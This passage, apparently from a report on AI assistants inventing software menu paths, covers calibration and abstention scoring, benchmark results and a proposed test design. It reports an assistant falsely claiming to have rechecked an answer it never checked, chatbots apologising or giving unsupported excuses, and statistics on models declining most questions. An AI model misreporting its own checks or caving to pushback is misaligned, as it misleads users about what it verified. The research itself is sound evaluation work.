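The calculation also assumes that the initial confidence is accurate. If the assistant gives a conventional but false path 98% confidence because the path sounds plausible, the same arithmetic leads the assistant to stand by something it invented. Responding well to an objection therefore depends on how well calibrated the assistant was before the user objected.

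### Why an apology is weak evidence

An assistant can apologise and agree that a menu item doesn't exist without knowing anything about the product, because the user has just said so. Its agreement therefore doesn't show that it knew this all along. It may have learned the fact but failed to use it, sensibly inferred from the objection that its answer was wrong, or simply deferred to the user.

An assistant can also apologize or concede as a habit of style, without changing its answer. In Lee's test with long replies, OLMo 2 7B opened 80% of its replies to the challenge with a concession, such as "You're right" or an apology, yet it abandoned only 20% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones. In many replies, it conceded the point and then gave the same answer again. This result comes from one small model.

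An assistant may even apologise for something it has no record of. In an example from *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025), a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, then asked what the topic had been. The paper argues that chatbots produce apologies because people say such things, and that chatbots lack the agency a genuine apology requires. Whether or not that argument is right, Copilot expressed regret before it knew which answer the user meant.

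An explanation that comes with an apology deserves similar caution. In another of their examples, a chatbot built on Llama said it could not provide links because of copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. When the user objected that this made no sense, it said its training data contained no web addresses and that it should not have made the earlier claims. It gave both explanations when asked, and the conversation contains no evidence for either.

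People also expect someone who apologises to try not to repeat the mistake. An assistant normally can't do this, because the conversation doesn't change its model. Ray received the same wrong advice again by email.

An assistant may still have had the relevant knowledge. Yang and Jia selected errors for which their models did, which they established by asking separate questions before the test. The same approach would work for a menu. If the assistant says in a new conversation, without any hint from the user, that the app has no such item, that is better evidence of knowledge than an apology is.

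### Why a second invented path can follow

After apologizing, the assistant may invent another path. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but experiments on factual questions suggest that it would happen because an objection indicates that the answer is wrong without supplying the right one.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated these two kinds of information. The models answered short factual questions, and the user then asked again, agreed, objected or supplied an answer. "I think that's wrong" alone made answers less stable but rarely led to the correct one. The models fixed many errors when the user supplied the correct answer, but they also abandoned many right answers when the user supplied a plausible wrong one.

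Qwen2.5 7B made 81 errors that it did not correct when asked once to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, but supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the model could abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions behind these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly.

These results look less hopeful than Lee's, where a bare objection led Qwen3 4B to correct 43% of its wrong answers. The format probably explains part of the difference. On a four-option question, a model that abandons a wrong answer has only three others to choose from, and one of them is right. There are far more possible menu paths, so a question about a setting is closer to Tran's. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models under pressure gave up about 42%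 of their right answers but corrected only 12% to 14% of their wrong ones.

When an assistant changes its answer, it may also falsely claim to have checked. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an arithmetic answer on the correct side of a threshold. After the user disagreed, it claimed to recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value on the other side. For a menu path, the equivalent could be "Sorry, I've checked again, and it's under Settings" from an assistant that has no documentation to check.

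The way a model writes answers makes a second guess easy to produce. In the earlier example, "Report a Problem" had a probability of 60% and "Send Feedback" 25%. If the objection ruled out "Report a Problem" and the remaining probabilities grew in proportion, "Send Feedback" would rise to 0.25/0.40, or about 63%. The second guess would then look slightly more certain than the first, although the assistant had received no new information in favour of it.

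To update soundly, the assistant should also consider that the product may not have the function. The figures below are invented, again with a 20% chance that a user misses a real menu item, independently for each path.

| Possibility | Before any search | After the user can't find path A | After the user can't find path B either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A is right | 48% | 16% | 21% |
| Path B is right | 20% | 32% | 9% |
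| Some other path is right | 12% | 19% | 26% |
| The product has no such function | 20% | 32% | 44% |

Each failed search makes it more likely that the function doesn't exist. After one, that is as likely as the function being at path B, and after two, it is the most likely explanation. But an assistant that has learned to answer "where is it?" with a location may keep suggesting new locations.

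## How are calibration and abstention scored?

How an assistant should respond to an objection depends on how accurate its initial confidence was, and nobody can judge that from a single answer. If the assistant gives a probability with each answer, researchers can compare the probabilities with the results. If it only answers or abstains, they can count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and decide how much each is worth. Both methods work for menu paths as well as trivia if someone can grade each answer as right or wrong, but the published scores below all come from general factual questions.

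### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose an assistant gives 100 menu paths. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them, and 42 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 22 of those are right. In total, 64 of the 100 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap in each bin and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

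ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example, accuracy is 70% in the first bin and 55% in the second:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

The assistant's confidence is therefore off by 14 percentage points on average, mostly because of the paths it gave at 90%.

The result depends on the choice of bins. Suppose another assistant is right on 80% of the 50 answers it gives at 90% confidence, and on 70% of the 50 it gives at 60%. With two bins, its ECE is 0.10. With one bin, the ECE is zero because the errors cancel out, leaving average confidence and accuracy both at 75%. Bins with few answers can instead make a calibrated assistant look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gave ten answers at 80% confidence, the share that turned out right would still differ from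 80% by about 10 points on average, by chance. A test with a few dozen menu paths is therefore too small to measure calibration well.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. If the first assistant had said 64% for each of its 100 paths, its ECE would be zero, but the user would have no idea which paths to doubt. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme examples to show that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model gave every answer 0% confidence, it would have no calibration error if it was always wrong and the largest possible error if it was always right. They were commenting on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions that reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Most models had calibration errors above 70% on it when every reported accuracy was below 30%.

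The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (confidence_i − outcome_i)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36:

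Brier = (42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.25

More than half of this comes from the 18 wrong paths that the assistant gave at 90%.

An assistant can't expect to improve its Brier score by misstating its confidence. If a path has a 40% chance of being right, saying 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, while saying 90% gives a worse 0.49.

The drawback is that the score combines several things in one number. In the example, it breaks down as follows:

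0.25 = 0.025 − 0.0054 + 0.2304

The first term, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measures miscalibration. The second measures how much accuracy differs between the two groups of answers, and a larger difference lowers the score. The third, 0.64 × 0.36, depends only on overall accuracy. It is by far the largest, so Brier scores from an easy test and a hard one are not comparable. The assistant that always says 64% would score 0.23, better than 0.25, even though its confidence does not indicate which paths are right.

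AUROC measures the missing quality, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler definition. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

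The example has 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 42 × 18 = 756 of them, and the two are tied in 1,152:

AUROC = (756 + 576) / 2,304 ≈ 0.58

A perfect score is 1. The earlier figures for P(IK) and for the four models that could abstain were AUROCs, so 0.5 is again no better than chance.

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.58 if the assistant had said 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%. The score also depends on the mix of questions. If a test combined common settings with obscure ones, an assistant could get a high AUROC just by being less confident about the obscure ones, even if its confidence were useless for telling which of the obscure paths were right.

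The table compares the original assistant with two alternatives that give the same 100 paths.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Corrected to 70% or 55% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |
| Always 64% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Correcting the numbers removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged, for the same reason that adjusting a model's temperature doesn't make its wrong answers easier to pick out. Readers can't tell the second assistant from the third by the ECE alone.

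### Scoring the decision to abstain

When an assistant can abstain, the two basic measures are how often it answers and how often those answers are right:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective accuracy = right answers / questions answered

If the assistant in the example gave only the paths it rated at 90% confidence and abstained on the rest, its coverage would be 60% and its selective accuracy 70%, up from 64% when it answers every question. The user would avoid 18 wrong paths but lose 22 right ones.

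Each measure is easy to maximise at the expense of the other. An assistant that answers one easy question and declines 99 others has a selective accuracy of 100%, and one that answers everything has full coverage. Researchers therefore often plot a risk-coverage curve. They rank the answers from most to least confident and calculate the share of wrong answers among the first k:

risk at coverage k/N = wrong answers among the k most confident / k

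Risk is 1 minus selective accuracy. The table shows two points on the example's curve, next to the best and worst cases for an assistant with the same 64 right answers.

| Coverage | Risk in the example | Confidence carries no information | Confidence ranks every right answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 36% | 0% |
| 100% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

At 60% coverage, the assistant's confidence reduces the risk by 6 points out of a possible 36.

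The curve shows which trade-offs are available, but not which one the assistant will make. An assistant that doesn't give probabilities produces only one point, and researchers have to change its instructions to get others. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini give two points, with a risk of 57% when it answered 37% of the questions and 78% when it had to guess and answered nearly all of them.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

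Choosing between two points on the curve requires a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. The usual method is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty of L points for a wrong answer:

score = right answers − L × wrong answers

If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is better than abstaining when:

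p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

This t is the confidence threshold. In the table, model A answers all 100 questions, while model B abstains on 30.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | A: 70 right, 30 wrong | B: 62 right, 8 wrong, 30 abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 62 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 38 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is the number of right answers, which rewards guessing. The ranking changes at quite a low threshold. If the models give the same answers to the 70 questions that B attempts, 8 of A's other 30 answers are right, or 27%, so B scores higher at any threshold above 27%.

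No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. The harm from a false menu path also varies. A false path to the font settings wastes a minute, while one that ends at a reset button could erase the user's data. Kalai and colleagues also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how far apart they are.

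Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. The open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose also state the penalty in the question. Without that statement, the question doesn't show whether guessing is better than abstaining, and the test partly measures how well the model guesses the scoring rules.

A rubric can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead of deducting three points for each error. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and nothing for an error. Model A then gets 70 points and model B gets 62 + 30 × 0.75 = 84.5. Subtracting 75 from each total and dividing by 0.25 gives the penalty scores again, −20 and 38. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their main experiment because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A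 small test with penalties gave similar results.

### Four frontier models with and without stated penalties

The experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The code's instructions, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which the team used. All four models now have successors.

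The method checks for consistency by having the model answer the question twice, independently, and then judge whether the two answers agree. The model gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule. The table gives the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

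| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it removed 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it.

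The researchers then stated the rule in each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The table gives average scores per question for the two lowest penalties. The middle column uses the answers from the first part of the experiment, when the questions did not mention the penalty.

| Model | L = 0, stated | L = 0, stated, with check | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 1, stated, with check |
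|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, where errors carry no penalty, so a prompt that picked the better of the two answers replaced the consistency check there. This gained only one or two points and required three calls to the model instead of one.

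Stating the penalty also helped. At L = 1, doing so without any check raised all four scores, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

However, they abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that selective accuracy was below the threshold, so each model was right on fewer than 75% of the answers it gave when the threshold was 75%, and on fewer than 90% when it was 90%.

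GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in the earlier abstention experiment and was far too cautious about stated thresholds. But it is an older model and was choosing from four options, while these models had to produce their own answers. Answering a question about a menu path is more like the second task, which suggests that overconfidence is the more likely problem.

Kalai and colleagues did not intend the experiment to compare models, since they used default settings and did not equalise costs. SimpleQA may also contain some wrong reference answers, which would matter most at the 90% threshold, where a few correct answers marked wrong can make a score negative.

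They acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are more realistic, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Their scoring also has no category for hedged answers, so "I think it's under Help, but I'm not sure" would count the same as a flat instruction to open Help.

### What the main benchmarks measure

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test designed to be quick to run and hard for the models of the time. Its questions cover topics such as history, science, art and television. GPT-4o and the Claude models scored below 50%. The paper leaves open whether better results on short answers carry over to long ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers often report accuracy as the main SimpleQA result, although its creators did not intend this.

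SimpleQA Verified, a revised version with 1,000 questions, removes duplicates, balances the topics and types of answer, and resolves conflicts between sources. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy on it of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Accuracy on this test depended heavily on how willing a model was to answer. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore have scored at most 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct.

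In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models not to abstain. It chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models, and withdrew the scores measured without the instruction. The test now works much like an open rubric with no penalty. It is a fairer measure of what models can recall, but it no longer measures whether they abstain when they should.

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, measures how well models abstain. It combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should often decline to answer, because the answer is unknown, a necessary detail is missing or the question rests on a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason tended to make them worse at abstaining. Asking where to find a function that the product lacks also involves a false premise, so this benchmark covers a problem that SimpleQA leaves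 out.

AA-Omniscience, created by staff at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures both recall and abstention. An automated system wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, including companies' own documentation (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. One is which type of JavaScript error a particular operation causes. If the answer depends on a version number, the question includes it. The software questions are closer to menu paths than ordinary trivia is, but they are mostly for programmers, so testing menu paths requires questions built from real software.

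The models have no access to the web or other tools. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which instructs the model to give only the answer, or to be clear that it doesn't know or needs more context. The prompt describes either admission as better than a wrong answer but doesn't specify how much better, so it is only partly an open rubric.

Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question whose answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of answers in these four categories, Jackson and colleagues calculate:

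Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This is the penalty score with L = 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention. A menu path with the right menu but the wrong item could therefore receive no penalty, which may be too generous.

When the benchmark was launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with 4.8, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Scores have risen a great deal since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists these leaders:

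| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Net score (the new name for the index) | 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, Max setting |
| Accuracy | 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, Max setting |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, Medium setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, High setting |

Progress is probably even greater than it appears from these numbers, because the new version is harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and 600 that were already public. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

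The company also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of a model's total score and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. The index now gives some credit for abstaining, which partly meets Kalai and colleagues' recommendation.

### What a hallucination rate is a percentage of

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right:

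hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on the original version. An older leaderboard from Artificial Analysis confirms the 57%. The post mistakenly divides 86 by 57 to conclude that the model gave 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one.

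The two percentages have different denominators, so this division doesn't work. GPT-5.5 failed to give a correct answer to 43% of the questions, and 86% of those failures were wrong answers:

0.43 × 0.86 ≈ 0.37

The model therefore got about 37% of all questions wrong, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

The post also gives an accuracy of about 57% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is doubtful, because the second-highest accuracy on the older leaderboard was 56%. The figure may be their Intelligence Index score, which was 57 for both models.

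The table shows how different the same results look with different denominators. It counts the remaining 6% of questions as abstentions, although some may have received partially correct answers.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37 / 100 | 37% |
| Questions the model answered | 37 / 94 | 39% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 37 / 43 | 86% |

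Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the first of these, so their figures are not comparable with those from Artificial Analysis. The second measure is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to follow a menu path, because it is the chance that an answer they have received is wrong.

The third is useful because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it can get worse when the model improves. If GPT-5.5 had learned the answers to the 6% of questions it did not attempt, it would have got 63% right and 37% wrong. Its hallucination rate would have risen from 86% to 100%, even though it would have given no more wrong answers. Any model that answers every question either correctly or incorrectly, and gets at least one wrong, has a rate of 100%, whether it gets 10% of the questions right or 99%.

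A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

The current leaders differ in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate must be far higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's 4%. Fable leads when a wrong answer loses one point. With a nine-point penalty, the same answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, almost certainly below Gemini 4 Carbon's score. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the larger penalty, but the published scores can't show this.

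A test of menu paths should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their use, which they can't do from a single hallucination rate.

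## How can an assistant be tested on menu paths?

No published test appears to ask assistants for menu paths from memory and check the answers against a known version of the software. In the closest tests, Shi and colleagues showed the model a screen and usually supplied the possible answers, while Khurana and colleagues scored written instructions for only a few PowerPoint and Excel tasks.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers took 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security from Reddit posts, reworded them, and had 18 models answer each one five times. The models scored 82% on average. They scored lowest, 77%, on moderation tools, a topic that covers blocking people and reporting content and so probably involves many menus. But because menus change so quickly, the researchers left out every question whose answer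 depended on a particular version of an app or operating system, and a test of menu paths needs those questions.

The design described here is a proposal. Its parts come from published tests of other abilities, but nobody appears to have run the full test.

### Choosing the questions

A reasonable start would be 200 questions, with 40 of each kind in the table.

| Kind of question | Example | Good answer |
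|---|---|---|
| Common setting | How do I make only the text larger in Windows 11? | Settings, then Accessibility, then Text size |
| Rare setting | Where is the export option in a little-known accounting program? | The path, or an admission that the assistant doesn't know it |
| Recently moved setting | Where is a setting in version 12, if version 11 had it in another menu? | The new path |
| Non-existent setting | Where in the ChatGPT iPad app can I report a bug? (asked in October 2025) | The app has no such function |
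| Version left out | How do I report a shared ChatGPT link? | A question about the user's device, or separate steps for each |

Testers should measure how common a setting is rather than guess. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) counted how often terms and names appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and treated those with at least 500 matches as common and those with 15 or fewer as rare. For menus, testers should count documents that mention both the product and the setting, since a label such as "General" also appears in many unrelated documents. The collection ends in 2023, so newer settings would look rarer than they are.

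For settings that have moved, testers should note when each model's training data ends, because a model trained before the move can at most warn the user that its information may be out of date. Testers could also ask about the old version to see whether the model knows both paths or only one.

Each of the five kinds of question needs its own result. Users probably ask about non-existent settings much less often than one time in five, so an average over all 200 questions would be a poor estimate of how often assistants are wrong in everyday use.

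### Inventing settings that sound real

The best non-existent settings to test an assistant with are ones that people have looked for. *OSWorld* (2024), a test of agents that operate a computer, has 369 tasks, of which 30 are impossible. The impossible tasks came from real users who wanted features that the software had dropped or never had. Support forums are a good source of such questions, especially when the company has replied that the product can't do what the user wants.

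Testers can also make up settings by recombining real ones. Jung and Gonen produced more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names this way. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only results that never appeared in their document collection, but a later web search flagged 4.6% of those they checked as existing. The problem would probably be worse with menus, because developers may already have built any sensible combination of two real features. For example, "Back up photos" and "Export contacts" give "Back up contacts", which many phones have.

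Each invented setting should therefore come with evidence that it is missing. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) has a useful format for this. When its task generator writes a task that an agent can recognise as impossible only by exploring, it must also name the screen that confirms the option is absent and list the options that are there instead.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful attempt had used. A tester could similarly delete a menu item from open-source software. The test would be fair only if the assistant could see the screen or the modified documentation, because an assistant that answers from memory can know only the standard version.

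The wording of a test question can greatly affect the result. Jung and Gonen asked some models whether an invented term existed and, separately, what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on 6% of the questions about existence and 42% of the questions about meaning. "Does this app have a bug-report form?" and "Where is this app's bug-report form?" may produce a similar gap. Users who want to find something will usually ask the second question, so that result matters more. However, a model that answers only the first correctly has some relevant knowledge that it fails to use.

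A test should ask about real settings in the same wording as invented ones, because otherwise an assistant could do well by denying that any setting exists. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

### Fixing the right answers

*HalluWorld* (2026) defines a hallucination as an observable error relative to an explicit reference world. For menu paths, the reference world is one exact release of the software on one operating system, with a stated language, region and account type.

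*OSWorld* keeps its software fixed by running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved and restored. It also reads the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen controls that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. A tester could write a script that opens each menu and saves the tree. The saved trees would form a searchable record of the labels and their positions, including any second route to the same setting.

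The record would have gaps, because some commands appear only when the user has selected a picture or opened a certain kind of file, and some programs label their controls badly. Two people should therefore try each path by hand and look independently for each setting that is supposed to be missing, since one person might overlook a setting that exists. Students with basic software skills completed only about 72% of the *OSWorld* tasks, although those tasks involve much more than finding a setting.

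The work takes time. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours on *OSWorld*, although much of that time went into setting up files and writing programs to check the results, which a test of menu paths wouldn't need. Even so, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that no automated process verifies that all of *OSWorld*'s tasks are feasible.

Testers can use help pages to find questions, but can't rely on them alone for the answers. A page may describe an earlier version, give only one of two correct routes, or use a label that differs from the one in the translated software. It will rarely mention functions that the product lacks. If the tester takes the answer key from an outdated page and an assistant with search reads the same page, the test will mark a wrong path as right.

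A tester can't freeze websites and many phone apps in this way, because the company can change them from its own servers. The tester can only record the menus just before and after the test, then drop any question whose answer changed.

### Grading the answers

A menu path is useful only if every step works. Suppose an assistant sends the user to Settings, Privacy, Location, and then an item that doesn't exist. Three of the four steps are correct, but a score of 75% would be misleading because the user never reaches the setting. *HelpBench* scores advice by adding up points, so a reply to one of its questions could include every required fact and one serious falsehood and still get 16 of the 21 points for factual content. Adding up points may be reasonable for general advice, where the reader can use the rest of the reply.

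The grader should first decide whether the complete path works, then mark each step as correct, real but in another place, nonexistent, or too vague to check. The first faulty step shows how far the user would get. The vague category is needed for instructions like "go to settings and adjust the preferences", which contains no false label but doesn't tell the user which setting to change. Trend Micro gives this as an example of a suspicious instruction.

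The result for the whole answer depends on whether the setting exists:

| Reply | The setting exists | The setting does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| A specific path | Right if it works, otherwise wrong | Wrong |
| "There is no such setting" | Wrong | Right |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | Abstention |
| A working path to a different setting | Wrong | Wrong, unless the reply says that it is an alternative |

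The last row covers what Jung and Gonen call silent substitution, in which a model answers about something similar instead, without saying so. Their measure doesn't address this problem, which matters for menus, as Copilot's advice in Microsoft's advertisement showed.

The grader should score hedging separately from correctness. "I think it's under Help" and "It's under Help" are both wrong if the item isn't there, but the first gives the user some warning. The grader should also note whether the hedge is about where the item is, as with OpenAI's support bot, or about whether it exists.

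Abstentions need checking too. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found false information in 17% of them. An assistant might say it doesn't know a setting's current location, but confidently claim that the setting used to be in a menu that never contained it.

Grading thousands of replies by hand would be slow, so most recent tests use another model as the grader. *HelpBench* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores had a correlation with experts' scores of 0.96 (1 is perfect) on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria such as tone. The researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions until the correlation stopped improving, so it may be lower on new answers. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant bias, because taking ten points off every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

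For menu paths, it would be more informative to have people grade a random sample of answers and count the automated grader's two kinds of mistake. Suppose 20% of answers are really confabulations, and the grader misses 10% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other answers:

measured rate = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

The measured rate is only two percentage points too high, but 4 of every 22 flagged answers are not confabulations, so a tester who studied the flagged answers would be misled more often than they would expect from the two-point error.

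### Running the test with search, without it, and repeatedly

Testers should ask the assistant each question both with and without search. Without search, the test measures which menu paths the assistant can give correctly from its training, and whether it says so when it can't. The test with search is closer to what many users get. Testers have to check whether the assistant searched, because the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may do so before they answer.

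Web search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, and includes questions about papers or artworks that don't exist. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best setup tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Newer models may do better.

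Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped models abstain on invented terms, probably because it found nothing. A search for a missing setting is less likely to find nothing, since it will return pages about similar settings or other products. Retrieval can also return instructions for the wrong version. Khurana's assistant received the passages of documentation most similar in meaning to the user's question, and instructions for last year's menus can be just as similar as this year's. Testers should save the pages the assistant retrieved so they can tell whether an error came from the page or the model.

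One answer to each question isn't enough, because the model picks its words partly at random. The company may also change the model or its instructions, and search results change from day to day. Asking each question five times in one session, as *HelpBench* did on a larger scale, measures the random variation. Measuring the effects of the other changes requires asking again on other days.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions of public interest to leading models every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One of its five criteria was consistency, which it defined as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. Many answers were reliable, but models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent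 answer altogether.

Full Fact also found two kinds of error that have close parallels in menu directions. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, as an assistant does when it gives the old path to a setting that has moved. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, much as an assistant might give iPhone steps to someone with an Android phone. Full Fact asked about subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, so its results don't show how often either error occurs with menus.

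An average score doesn't show this kind of inconsistency. An assistant that is right 60% of the time might always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, or it might be right three times out of five on every question. Asking again would often help the user in the second case, but in the first it would just produce the same false path. A report should also give the shares of questions that the assistant got right every time, some of the time and never.

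With 200 questions, two search conditions and five runs, each assistant would produce 2,000 answers in a single session.

### Objecting to the answer

The second part of the test measures how the assistant reacts when the user says they can't find the item. The tester picks both right and wrong paths from the assistant's own answers and gives the same reply to each, such as "I've looked, but I can't see that item." The objection is true only for the wrong paths. If the wording varied, the assistant might react to the user's tone rather than to what it knows about the menu.

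Suppose the tester objects to 50 paths of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Withdrawn | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong paths, true objection | 48 | 2 |
| 50 right paths, false objection | 35 | 15 |

Recall is 48/50, or 96%. Precision is much lower, because 35 of the 83 withdrawn paths were right:

48 / (48 + 35) = 48/83 ≈ 58%

High recall alone doesn't show that an assistant is selective, because one that withdrew every path would have 100% recall and 50% precision on this test. The assistant in the example is only a little more selective than that.

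Precision also depends on how many of the objections are true. If nine out of ten real objections were justified, the same assistant's precision would be:

(0.9 × 0.96) / (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.70) ≈ 93%

The two withdrawal rates, 96% for wrong paths and 70% for right ones, don't change with the mix of right and wrong paths, so they are the better figures to publish.

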